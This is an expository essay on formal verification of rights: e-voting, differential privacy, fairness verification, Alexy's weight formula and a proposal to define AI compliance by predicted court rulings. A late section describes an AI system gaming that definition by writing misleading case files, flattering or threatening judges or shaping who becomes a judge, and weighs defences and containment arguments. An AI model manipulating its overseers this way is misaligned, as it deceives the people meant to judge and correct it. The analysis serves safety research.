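In March 2026, Basel-Stadt could not decrypt 2,048 electronic votes. Swissinfo reported that the USB sticks needed to open the ballot box failed, although officials had entered the correct code. The fault lay in the canton's procedures, not in Swiss Post's system. Nobody had manipulated the votes, so verifiability held, but the votes did not count towards the result. Verifiability lets people detect a false result. The Basel voters also needed a liveness property, which requires that the canton eventually counts every registered vote. The canton has suspended its e-voting trials until the end of 2026, according to Swissinfo.

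The codes also protect an election only if voters compare them. Suppose malware changes 100 votes. If every voter checks, and each wrong code has a one-in-a-thousand chance of escaping notice, the chance that nobody notices is 1 in 10^300. If only one voter in fifty checks, that chance is about 13%. The Federal Chancellery says that the proofs work only if voters examine them and report any doubts. It suggests research into how many voters do so.

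For secrecy, the rules assume that the voter's own laptop is trustworthy, so the theorem still holds even if malware reads Maria's screen and learns how she votes. The Chancellery chose this assumption to keep voting easy. Votes can also be revealed in small districts. If all twelve voters in a hamlet vote yes, anyone who reads the result knows how each of them voted. This still satisfies the formal definition, because swapping two identical votes changes nothing. None of these formulas covers a husband who stands behind his wife while she votes, which is also a problem with voting by post.

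### Differential privacy

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life and personal data. For published statistics, the best-developed formal substitute is *differential privacy*, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006. A *mechanism* M takes a database and returns a partly random answer. It is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of answers,

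Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ S)

Under ε-differential privacy, changing one person's record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. If ε = 0, no record can affect the answer, so the answer is useless. Like vote secrecy, differential privacy is a hyperproperty.

Suppose the benefits office wants to know how many claimants have undeclared work, and nobody will admit to it. It can use *randomised response*, a technique that goes back to Warner in 1965. Each claimant secretly tosses a coin. After heads, they answer truthfully. After tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth. They therefore give the true answer with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4:

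| | Says "yes" | Says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Has undeclared work | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Has none | 1/4 | 3/4 |

In each column, the larger probability is three times the smaller. So e^ε = 3, and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

The office can still estimate the total. If a share p of claimants has undeclared work, the expected share of "yes" answers is 3p/4 + (1 − p)/4, which is 1/4 + p/2. If 3,000 out of 10,000 claimants say yes, p is about 10%. The margin of error is roughly 1.8 percentage points, about three times the 0.6 that honest answers to a direct question would give.

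The definition also limits what the office can learn about one person. If the office put the chance that Omar has undeclared work at 10% before the survey, or odds of 1 to 9, a yes from him would raise the odds to 3 to 9, a chance of 25%. No answer could raise them further. But if the office repeats the survey every month with fresh coins, each answer can triple the odds again. After a year, they could be 3^12, or 531,441, times higher, which leaves Omar with effectively no protection. A real guarantee must therefore limit the total ε over all the questions anyone asks.

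### A correct proof and four leaky programs

The standard method for counts is the *Laplace mechanism*, which adds random noise to the true count. The probability density of noise x is proportional to e^(−ε|x|). One person can change the count by at most 1, so the noise needed to reach a given answer also changes by at most 1, and its density changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

*Probabilistic Relational Reasoning for Differential Privacy* (Barthe et al., 2012) gave machine-checked proofs in Coq that the Laplace mechanism and several others are differentially private. *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits for Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) described an attack on programs that used the Laplace mechanism. All four general-purpose differential privacy systems publicly available at the time were vulnerable to it.

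The theorem relies on exact arithmetic, while the programs used floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits. For example, a program on a computer that keeps three significant digits might publish 0.0123 when the true count is either 0 or 1. If the count is 0, the noise was 0.0123, which the computer can represent. If the count is 1, the noise would have to be −0.9877, which has four digits. The nearest available number is −0.988, which would give 0.0120. The published number therefore reveals with certainty that the count is 0. No value of ε describes this program, because the answer 0.0123 is possible for one database and impossible for the other. Real computers keep about 16 digits, which still leaves gaps between the numbers they can represent.

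One remedy is to use whole-number noise and also prove the sampling program correct. De Medeiros and colleagues did this in *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024). Their library, SampCert, has over 12,000 lines of Lean and includes verified samplers for two common kinds of noise. Amazon uses these samplers in its cloud services. A verified sampler still needs a good source of random bits. Its running time can also reveal the size of the noise, as Jin and colleagues found for whole-number samplers in *Are We There Yet?* (2022).

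Even a perfect implementation would leave out much of what the law protects. Data protection law requires the office to have a lawful reason for collecting the data, tell people what it is for, and let them see and correct their records. Differential privacy covers none of these requirements. It also permits harmful conclusions about groups. If the survey shows that most taxi drivers who claim benefits have undeclared work, the office may start inspecting all of them, including Omar, who refused to take part. Under the definition, he loses no privacy, because the survey would have shown the same without his data.

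### Verifying equal treatment

European law prohibits discrimination on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, religion and disability. It distinguishes *direct* discrimination, which means treating somebody worse because of such a characteristic, from *indirect* discrimination, where a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification.

The equal-treatment rule for the benefits office covered files that were identical apart from nationality. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), Dwork and colleagues generalised the idea to people who are merely similar. For any two people x and y, with M for the decision procedure,

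difference between M(x) and M(y) ≤ difference between x and y

The formula requires that similar people receive similar results. Someone has to define how to measure similarity between people and between results, and most of the moral judgement is in those definitions. If a gap in employment counts as a large difference between people, a program that penalises those who left work to raise children can satisfy the formula.

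Verifiers mostly check the narrower version, in which two people differ only in a protected characteristic. Their test cases come from a few public datasets: 1,000 German loan applicants, answers from the 1994 American census, customers of a Portuguese bank, and American defendants. In *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (2020), Urban and colleagues worked mainly with networks of at most a few dozen hidden units. In *Fairify* (2023), Biswas and Rajan checked 25 networks that others had trained on the census, loan and bank data. Their tool divides the possible inputs into regions, removes units that stay inactive throughout a region, and uses an SMT solver to search for two people who differ only in, say, sex but get different decisions. For each region, the solver finds such a pair, proves there is none, or runs out of time.

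*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2025) computes the percentage of possible individuals for whom a network is provably fair. This distinguishes a network that treats 99% of them fairly from one that treats 40% fairly, though both would fail a yes-or-no test. But the percentage is of possible individuals, not actual applicants, so even at 99%, the people who actually apply may be concentrated in the remaining 1%.

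Much larger networks can be checked for fairness if a tiny chance of error is acceptable. *VeriFair* (2019), by Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, draws random people from a model of the population until it has enough evidence to decide whether the network is fair. It checked a network more than 100,000 times as large as the largest in earlier fairness verification work. The reliability of its results depends on how well the population model matches the people who will face the network's decisions.

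None of these results comes close to covering the language models that some employers now use to sort job applications.

### Looking for unfair scores one applicant at a time

A university that buys a scoring program may not be allowed to inspect its internal workings. In *Software doping analysis for human oversight*, Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2024) adapt a method they had developed for another kind of hidden misbehaviour, cheating on diesel emissions tests. For years, some carmakers sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during it. The cheating was easy because regulators used a single, precisely defined test.

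*Robust cleanness* also covers drives similar to the official test. A contract specifies the standard inputs, such as the speeds in the official test, how to measure the distance between two inputs or two outputs, and two limits, κᵢ and κₒ. If a drive stays within κᵢ of the official test, its emissions must stay within κₒ of the official result. A car breaks the contract if it pollutes far more when driven a few km/h faster than the test prescribes.

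A variant called *func-cleanness* replaces the two fixed limits with a function f. For a program P that always gives the same output for the same input, it requires

dₒ(P(i), P(i′)) ≤ f(dᵢ(i, i′))

for every standard input i and every input i′, where dᵢ and dₒ measure the differences between inputs and between outputs. This has the same form as the rule about similar people, except that f decides how much the result may change.

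Biewer and colleagues imagine a university that scores applicants for a doctoral programme by their grades, a test result and the ranking of their last university. An employee, Unica, rejects everyone below a threshold unless she finds something wrong with the score. She can't check every case by hand, so a monitor runs the scoring program on imaginary applicants who resemble the real one and looks for any who get a very different score. It doesn't need to read the program's code. Suppose an applicant with an average grade of 3.60 scores 58, and an otherwise identical one with 3.61 would score 71. If f allows a difference of only 2 points for such a small change, the monitor alerts Unica.

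Each alert comes with a pair that anyone can recheck. The search is partly random and may miss a pair, so the absence of an alert proves nothing. Unica still makes the decision, in line with the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The monitor can't determine whether the ranking of an applicant's last university should count at all. If the ranking puts all universities in poor countries at the bottom, scores can change smoothly from one applicant to the next and still shut out people from those countries.

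### Why three kinds of equality don't fit together

Other definitions of fairness compare groups instead of individuals. Suppose the benefits office uses a program to choose which claimants to inspect for overpayments. Groups A and B have 1,000 claimants each, and the office has overpaid 50% of group A and 20% of group B. The program is equally precise for both groups, in that 80% of the people it flags in each have been overpaid. It also misses 20% of the overpaid claimants in each group.

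| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaid | 500 | 200 |
| Overpaid and flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged in total | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged by mistake | 100 | 40 |
| Not overpaid | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

A claimant in group A who has done nothing wrong is four times as likely to face an inspection as one in group B. The programmers didn't cause this gap through carelessness. For a base rate b, a precision v and a miss rate m, the false-positive rate is always

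b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If v and m are the same for both groups, so are the last two factors. Groups with different base rates must then have different false-positive rates, unless the program makes no false accusations or catches nobody. Chouldechova published this formula in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017).

To lower group A's false-positive rate to 5%, the office has to give up either equal precision or equal miss rates between the groups. If it keeps the precision at 80%, the program can flag only 25 people by mistake and therefore 100 correctly, so it misses 80% of the overpayments in group A. If it keeps the miss rate at 20%, the program has to flag 400 people correctly and only 25 by mistake. This raises its precision in group A to 94%, which requires a better program. The office could also be stricter with one group, but then two claimants with otherwise identical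 files would be treated differently, which breaks the equal-treatment rule.

The conflict became famous through COMPAS, a program that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend. In *Machine Bias* (2016), ProPublica reported that COMPAS had wrongly rated 44.9% of the black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of the white ones. Its maker replied that a given score meant about the same risk of reoffending for both groups, which can be true even if ProPublica's figures are correct.

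Biewer and colleagues share the view that the many definitions complement each other more than they compete. This is reasonable for measurement, because an office can compute and publish all these rates, but it doesn't help an office that has to choose a threshold. The base rates also need scrutiny. If inspectors used to visit mainly group A, the records show more overpayments there partly because inspectors looked for them less in group B.

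### The objection that equality law depends on context

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that European equality law can't be reduced to any of these formulas. The courts have deliberately avoided fixed rules and decide case by case whom to compare with whom, how large a disadvantage has to be, what evidence counts and whether the disadvantage is justified, which includes a test of proportionality.

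A case from the 1990s shows how much depends on such choices. British employees could complain of unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition. The disparity looks larger among those who failed it, because the rule excluded 22.6% of men and 31.1% of women, a rate about 38% higher for women. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the European Court of Justice compared the people who met the condition and said that the difference did not, on the face of it, appear considerable. But it added that a smaller disparity could also be evidence of discrimination if it persisted over a long period. The court did not say how long that period must be, so a programmer turning the judgment into a formula would have to decide.

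The objection is right about indirect discrimination, and a proof that a program satisfies a formula can't show that it complies with the law. But a verifier can also find violations without a complete definition. If it finds two files that differ only in sex and lead to different decisions, the program has treated somebody worse because of their sex, and European law allows few exceptions for that. Under the equality directives, a claimant who establishes facts that suggest discrimination shifts the burden of proof to the other side. A pair of files that a court can itself run through the program would be strong evidence.

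Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell also accept measurement. They propose that developers routinely report *conditional demographic disparity*, a statistic that compares a group's share of the rejected applicants with its share of the accepted ones, within categories such as type of job. They leave judges to decide which categories are legitimate and how large a gap is too large.

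## Can respect for human rights as a whole be specified and verified?

The formulas for voting, privacy and equal treatment each cover part of one right. It would be hard to verify respect for all 30 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by writing a formula for each article and joining the formulas with "and", because the wording of the articles leaves open which actions they forbid.

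### Why a list of rights is not yet a specification

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, signed in 1950, protects everyone's "correspondence". In 2007 the European Court of Human Rights held that this includes emails an employee sends from work. No one in 1950 could have worked that out from the word alone, just as no one today can tell from it whether it covers what people type to a chatbot. A formula, however, needs a condition *correspondence(x)* that is either true or false for every x.

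The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this feature of legal language *open texture*. His example was a rule against vehicles in a park. A car is clearly a vehicle, but the rule doesn't settle whether roller skates or a toy car count. Hart thought careful drafting could reduce such doubts but never remove them. Lawmakers can't foresee every case, and until a case arises they often haven't decided what they want. This problem is worse than the one with the benefits office's notice rule, where the formula failed to match the purpose, because here people may not yet have a purpose definite enough for a formula to match.

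An engineer can handle some of this by adding a third answer, "ask a person", and proving that the system never acts on a doubtful case without asking, though somebody still has to specify which cases are doubtful.

Most rights are also qualified, so not every interference violates them. Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, list three questions that a court usually has to answer. Which rights are relevant? Does the conduct interfere with them? If so, does the law permit the interference? In symbols, action a violates right R when

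interferes(a, R) ∧ ¬justified(a, R)

For an absolute right, such as the right not to be tortured, *justified* is always false. Specifying a qualified right mostly means defining when *justified* is true, which the term alone leaves open.

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine data from several public bodies and pick out people who might be committing benefit fraud. In 2020 a court in The Hague held that this interfered with private life and that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But it ruled that the law behind SyRI did not strike a fair balance between the two, partly because outsiders could not check how the system chose people. A proof that SyRI used only the data the law allowed would not have changed the ruling, because the court objected to the law itself.

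Rights can also conflict. If a newspaper's website deletes a comment about a politician's illness, it restricts free speech, but if it leaves the comment up, it may expose private facts. A specification that banned both restricting speech and exposing private facts would permit neither choice. Bajgar and Horenovsky point out that nobody can say in advance which right comes first, because courts weigh them case by case.

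### Weighing rights with numbers

The German legal theorist Robert Alexy has tried to make this weighing more exact. Before it begins, a court asks whether the measure pursues a legitimate aim, whether it helps to achieve that aim, and whether a milder measure would work just as well. If the measure passes these tests, the court weighs the two sides. Together the tests are known as *proportionality*. For the weighing, Alexy proposes a *weight formula*, which in slightly simplified notation is

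W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

I₁ is how seriously the measure interferes with the right, and I₂ is how seriously forgoing the measure would harm the competing right or public interest. A₁ and A₂ are the importance of the two sides apart from this case. All four take the value 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious). R₁ and R₂ are the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side, which is 1 if they are certain, 1/2 if they are plausible and 1/4 if they are not obviously false. If W is above 1, the right prevails, and if it is below 1, the other side does. If W is exactly 1, the legislature is free to choose.

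Alexy applies this to a case that Germany's Constitutional Court decided in 1992. The satirical magazine *Titanic* had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A lower court ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks. The Constitutional Court considered the payment a serious interference with free expression, so I₁ = 4. It regarded "born murderer" as satire that harmed the officer's personality rights moderately at most. With everything else equal, W = 4/2 = 2, and the magazine shouldn't have had to pay for that remark. "Cripple" was a serious insult, so W = 4/4 = 1, and the magazine had to pay for it.

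A proof assistant can easily confirm that 4/2 is greater than 1, but the 2 is a judge's rating of how hurtful the phrase "born murderer" is. A judge who thought it as hurtful as "cripple" would replace the 2 with a 4 and reach the opposite result.

Disagreement over several factors can change the result even more. Suppose the benefits office wants to read every claimant's bank statements to look for fraud. Everybody agrees that privacy and preventing fraud are equally important in general, and that reading the statements would certainly interfere with privacy:

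| Who rates it | Harm to privacy | Harm from fraud | Reliability of the claim that reading statements helps | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claimants' lawyer | 4 | 2 | 1/2 | 4 |
| A judge | 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| The office | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1/2 |

All three have done the arithmetic correctly. The formula is still useful because it shows where they disagree and which of those disagreements could be settled by evidence. The office could check 500 accounts, with the owners' consent, to find out whether reading bank statements helps, but it can't determine by experiment whether the harm to privacy is moderate or serious.

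The choice of scale can also change the result. Suppose the interference is serious but the right has little general importance, and both ratings on the other side are moderate. On Alexy's scale of 1, 2 and 4, the two sides tie, since 4 × 1 = 2 × 2. On a scale of 1, 2 and 3, the ratio would be (3 × 1)/(2 × 2) = 3/4, and the right would lose. Alexy chose the steeper scale because he holds the reasonable but unproven view that a right should be harder to override as the interference grows.

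### Leaving the definition to a court

Bajgar, a computer scientist, and Horenovsky, a legal scholar, propose that conduct complies with human rights if a particular system of courts or commissions would judge that it does. They therefore don't have to define each right. An AI system would need to predict how the judges would rule on each plan and drop the plans they would find in violation, but it wouldn't need a theory of privacy, for example.

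The proposal covers only negative rights, starting with those that almost every country already protects, such as the rights to life, bodily security, property and freedom from torture. Bajgar and Horenovsky see no reason why every AI system should have to provide health care or pensions. They also expect governments to agree more easily on negative rights, because even an authoritarian state doesn't want machines attacking people in its streets on their own initiative. Some rights have both positive and negative parts. The right to health care, for example, is mainly positive, but it also means that nobody should obstruct a patient's access to care.

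An international convention would list the protected rights, and countries could add to it later. National courts would deal with companies, and an international agency with its own commissions could settle disputes between states. Judges would see only a small fraction of cases. Private firms, under strict public supervision, would supply most of the training data and perhaps ready-made prediction modules that work like an automated lawyer.

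The predictor receives a description of a plan and its circumstances, and returns the penalty the system should expect for violating rights. Cutting off somebody's little finger carries a smaller penalty than killing them, if both are equally likely. The system may not carry out any plan whose expected penalty exceeds a threshold. Below the threshold, the penalty still counts against the plan. The threshold can't be zero, because almost everything carries some risk. Bajgar and Horenovsky cite the roughly 1.3 road deaths a year that Americans put up with for every 10,000 vehicles, but hope that AI systems can do much better.

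The predictor can learn from the Strasbourg court's judgments, statutes, human ratings of imaginary plans, and what people avoid doing in ordinary life. None of these is enough by itself. Most past judgments, for example, concern what states and people did, and an AI system may find ways to harm people that no court has considered.

Formal verification is useful in this scheme when a simple constraint is *sufficient* for respecting a right, even if it doesn't define the right. Bajgar and Horenovsky give the example of a machine that keeps a minimum distance from people. The hospital robot's braking shield is a constraint of this kind. A proof that the robot always stops in time also shows that it respects bodily security, provided it has no other way of hurting anyone. Engineers can therefore prove compliance with part of a right without knowing the right's exact limits. However, the constraint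 usually forbids some harmless conduct as well.

The definition has an advantage over a list of formulas, because the courts it relies on have the authority to decide doubtful cases and can change their rulings as society changes. But what a court "would" decide isn't always a definite fact. In 2009 seven Strasbourg judges held unanimously that crucifixes in Italian state-school classrooms violated the Convention. In 2011 the court's Grand Chamber ruled 15 to 2 in the same case that they did not. The definition could make the highest body's decision final, but nobody could have looked up that decision in 2010.

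Bajgar and Horenovsky reply that a system can avoid anything that might count as a violation anywhere in the adjudication system, and should ask a person or do nothing if it is unsure. This works for the hospital robot, which can stand still, but less well for the newspaper's website, where deleting the comment and leaving it up may both violate a right. People may also post more doubtful comments there in an hour than the editors can read in a day.

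### How large must the penalty be?

Bajgar and Horenovsky want respect for rights to take priority over the system's task, however much reward the task offers. They suggest a penalty for violations based on Rmax, the largest total reward the system can get from its task. The necessary size of the penalty can be worked out with simple algebra.

Suppose a plan violates a right with probability q, and the penalty for a violation is P. The plan is worth at most

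Rmax − qP

If the system can always do nothing, which is worth 0 and violates nobody's rights, it has a reason to choose the risky plan only if this number is positive, which requires q < Rmax/P. To make the system respect the right with probability p, the penalty must rule out every plan with a risk above 1 − p. So Rmax/P can be at most 1 − p, which means that P must be at least

Rmax/(1 − p)

The paper gives a different penalty, Rmax/p, and so does the 2022 preprint. The difference is enormous when p is close to 1:

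| Wanted probability of respecting the right | Penalty in the paper | Risk of violation it tolerates | Corrected penalty | Risk of violation it tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 Rmax | up to 50% | 2 Rmax | up to 50% |
| 90% | 1.11 Rmax | up to 90% | 10 Rmax | up to 10% |
| 99% | 1.01 Rmax | up to 99% | 100 Rmax | up to 1% |
| 99.9% | 1.001 Rmax | up to 99.9% | 1,000 Rmax | up to 0.1% |

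The paper's formula makes the penalty smaller the more reliably people want the system to respect a right. The formula would be correct if p were the highest acceptable probability of a violation, so Bajgar and Horenovsky probably confused the two probabilities. The mistake is easy to fix and doesn't affect the rest of the proposal, but it is a good argument for deriving such rules formally, because an engineer who used the formula as written would build a system that accepts almost certain violations.

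Even the corrected penalty gives a guarantee only under further assumptions. Rmax has to cover the whole period for which people want the guarantee. If a system takes 1,000 decisions, each with an independent 0.1% risk of a violation, the chance of at least one violation is about 63%.

Some tasks also have no largest reward. Bajgar and Horenovsky imagine a system that tries to give its owner as many happy descendants as possible. Its designers could cap the reward at 100, for example by counting 100 descendants as 90 and 1,000 as 99. But the owner might prefer a 25% chance of 1,000 descendants to a 50% chance of 100. With the capped reward, the first option is worth about 25 and the second 45, so the system would choose the second against the owner's wishes.

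The hardest assumption to meet is that the system has the true value of q. In practice it has only an estimate, and a system that compares thousands of plans will tend to choose those whose risk the predictor has underestimated. If the chosen plan has an estimated risk of 0.05% and the real risk is 20 times as high, the chance of a violation is 1%, ten times the limit in the last row.

### How well can software predict human-rights judgments?

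*The Judge Variable* (2025) describes how weaker results followed early successes. In 2016 Aletras and colleagues reported 79% accuracy on 584 Strasbourg cases, half of which involved violations. Critics pointed out that the sample was small and that similar methods did worse on larger ones. Neural networks reached up to 82% on 11,000 cases in 2019, but later work with 20,000 cases and more advanced networks produced more modest results.

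Other critics objected that the early program wasn't predicting anything, because it read material the court had released with its decision. Bajgar and Horenovsky agree that this matters, since the outcome a court favours often influences how it describes the facts. An AI system would have to judge its plan before anyone had written such a description.

*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) provides some evidence from another area of law about what happens without this help. Its forecasts of a win, a loss or a settlement used only documents that the parties had filed before the outcome. They were right for about 60% of documents, compared with 45% for always guessing the most common outcome. The most confident forecasts of a win or loss were right 95 to 97% of the time. This suggests that a system could act on confident predictions and get help with the rest. But an error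 rate of 3 to 5% is 30 to 50 times the 0.1% in the penalty example.

Language models can make such predictions with little special training. In a master's thesis, Fernandes used GPT-4o to sort applications to the Strasbourg court. It got 73% right and found 81% of the violations. Newer models may do better, but accuracy can be a misleading measure. *Predicting the Court* tested several models on every case argued in the US Supreme Court's 2025 term. Much of their success in predicting individual judges' votes came from the judges' usual political leanings rather than analysis of the case. A predictor that relies on voting patterns would be of little use for checking an AI system's plans, which have no such patterns.

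Researchers have therefore begun to examine the reasoning as well. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), GPT 5.4 forecast the outcomes of 30 recent Strasbourg cases about freedom of expression, and both people and language models assessed its arguments. Thirty cases are enough for a close reading but too few to measure accuracy well. For example, 24 correct forecasts would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 62% to 91%. Other tools pick out the passages in a case that most affected a prediction, but *Legal experts disagree with rationale extraction techniques* (2026) reports that lawyers disagreed with these passages as explanations.

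Part of the difficulty is that the court's judges can use the same doctrine to reach either result, as *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022) describes. Under this doctrine, states have a duty to take active steps to protect rights. The court may stress what the authorities failed to do and find a violation, or stress the efforts they made and find none. Some kinds of case, such as those about overcrowded prisons, are also typical of particular countries. A model that predicts the court's rulings may then score well by recognising the country, which would not help it judge whether a robot respects human rights.

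The figures also look worse outside a balanced test set. Suppose the benefits office's program makes 100,000 decisions a year, of which 1,000 violate someone's rights, and a predictor classifies 82% of both kinds correctly. It catches 820 violations and misses 180, but it also raises 17,820 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in twenty is justified.

Even with a much better predictor, one could not prove that the court would approve the system's plans. As with a network trained to recognise harmful answers, one could prove only that the predictor predicts approval. Concluding that the court would approve also requires evidence of how often its predictions match the court's judgments on plans of this kind, and for new kinds of plan there may be no judgments to compare them with.

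### Persuading the judges instead of respecting the right

Another weakness of defining compliance by what the judges would decide is that the system can influence what they know. Suppose the benefits office's program prepares the files that a judge reads. It suspends Omar's payment while he is in hospital and writes in his file that he "did not respond to the notice". The judge approves the suspension. If compliance means the judge's approval, the program has respected Omar's rights. The definition therefore has to refer to what the judge would decide if she knew all the relevant facts, and somebody independent of the program has to supply those facts.

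This is a form of specification gaming, and a more capable system could go further by flattering the judges, threatening them or influencing who becomes a judge. Bajgar and Horenovsky call manipulation one of the main open problems of their proposal. They are right that most other AI safety proposals share it, but it matters more here because the judges' opinion defines what counts as a violation.

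They suggest several defences. One is to make the penalty part of the system's goal, rather than use a separate filter to block some of its plans. A system with a separate filter gains by fooling the filter, but a system with the penalty in its goal also gains if it can fool whoever sets the penalty.

Another defence adapts an idea from research on systems that only answer questions. The AI system describes a plan and predicts its consequences, and a random draw decides whether the system may carry it out. If the plan goes ahead, people check whether the prediction was accurate. If it doesn't, a future panel judges the plan from the description, and the plan can't have influenced the panel because it was never carried out. Since the system doesn't know the result of the draw in advance, it has a reason to describe every plan honestly. The method would work best for plans with quick, visible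 effects. A false prediction about something nobody checks would go unpunished, and the office would have to give up some good plans at random.

The third suggestion is to give the judges AI assistants and let them revise old decisions. If a system got away with deception today, better-equipped judges might uncover it in 20 years and impose a higher penalty. This prospect deters a system less if it gives later rewards less weight, as many systems learn to do. If a system values each year at 90% of the one before, a penalty of 1,000 Rmax after 20 years counts as only about 122 Rmax, and the system will accept a 0.8% risk of it instead of 0.1%. The system may also use the 20 years to influence the future judges, which Bajgar and Horenovsky concede is a serious unsolved problem.

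### The argument that no computer can decide

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) argue in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that verification would fail even if everybody agreed on what was right. They imagine an engineer with a criminal past who has written software for a railway switch and hands over the source code. If the software never sends a train onto a track where people are working, a robot must release her and let her install it. Otherwise, the robot must keep her in custody. One choice is always right, and the code contains all the information needed to make it, but no algorithm makes the right choice for every program she might have written.

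The proof resembles the one for Rice's theorem, and it still works if she promises that her software always finishes quickly. Englert and colleagues reach the same conclusion about drones that inspect the software of self-driving convoys and must shoot only if that software is malicious.

The result concerns a robot that must be right about *every* program, and Englert and colleagues acknowledge that the programs it gets wrong may be rare and contrived. They also recommend a good way to avoid the problem, which is to require producers to supply a specification and a machine-checkable proof with their software.

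An honest engineer without a proof would stay in custody, but only because the robot in the story can release her only by installing her software. A real railway could send her home and keep the old switch. The theorem causes a moral problem only when refusing to trust a program does serious harm, for example when it means shooting at a convoy. Englert and colleagues use their result to support a ban on autonomous weapons. They also fear that a government whose weapon killed the wrong people could cite the theorem as an excuse.

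Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, make a similar argument about AI systems far more intelligent than people. They prove that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will harm people. They then assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program, and conclude that no algorithm can contain such a machine.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), argues, as Omohundro later did, that engineers don't need to judge arbitrary programs. Engineers could also build a very capable AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want it to solve aren't arbitrary. CSER adds that such a system might still be very hard to predict in practice.

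The argument also relies on a strict definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues require a method that both stops the machine whenever it would do harm and lets it act whenever it wouldn't. The theorem no longer applies without the second requirement, because a method can then stop the machine whenever harm can't be ruled out. The robot's braking shield does this, whatever program steers the robot.

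Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods might have an arbitrarily small error rate. They reject restricted systems because they think a machine needs full access to the world to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. This objection is partly right. A system can read everything about an epidemic while a few lines of code limit it to ranking ten vaccination plans that doctors have approved, but it then can't propose an eleventh plan that would save more lives.

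*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) argues that, since a network with a fixed number of layers always finishes, one could in principle run it on all 2^L inputs of L bits and check the results against a function J that separates acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones. For any realistic L, this would take far too long. Running J on each output as it appears, and replacing any that J rejects with a harmless one, takes much less computation. The paper also suggests building larger systems from parts and operations already proved acceptable.

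They say the main difficulty in practice is defining J. The impossibility proofs assume a definition of harm or of the morally right choice. Nobody has such a definition for human rights, so even a machine that could decide whether any given program finishes would not make respect for them much easier to verify.

### What the law asks for instead

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires certain users of high-risk systems to carry out a *fundamental-rights impact assessment* before they first use one, but European law doesn't require anyone to prove that a system respects human rights. Article 27 applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and those who use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to set prices for life and health insurance. Systems that help authorities decide who gets public benefits count as high-risk, so a benefits office in the EU that uses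 one would have to carry out an assessment.

The office has to describe:

- how it will use the system;
- for how long and how often;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect;
- what harm it could do to them;
- how people will oversee it;
- what the office will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

It must send the results to the authority that supervises the market for AI systems, and update its answers when they are no longer correct.

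The duty was to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed it to 2 December 2027, along with the other duties for systems of this kind. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) also gives a later date for high-risk systems, 2 August 2028, but that is for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices, to which Article 27 doesn't apply.

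A program could easily enforce the formal part of this duty by not starting until somebody has filed an assessment, but this wouldn't ensure that the assessment is any good. Article 27 doesn't set a level of risk at which the office must give up the system, and an official could complete the form in an afternoon without talking to any claimants.

The office can still use its proofs in the assessment. The theorem about the notice rule belongs there, with the definition of n and the assumptions about the post room, since a supervisor can check all of these. An official answering the question about affected groups might also think of the claimants in hospital. A patients' organisation would almost certainly think of them, but the Act only encourages the office to consult one.
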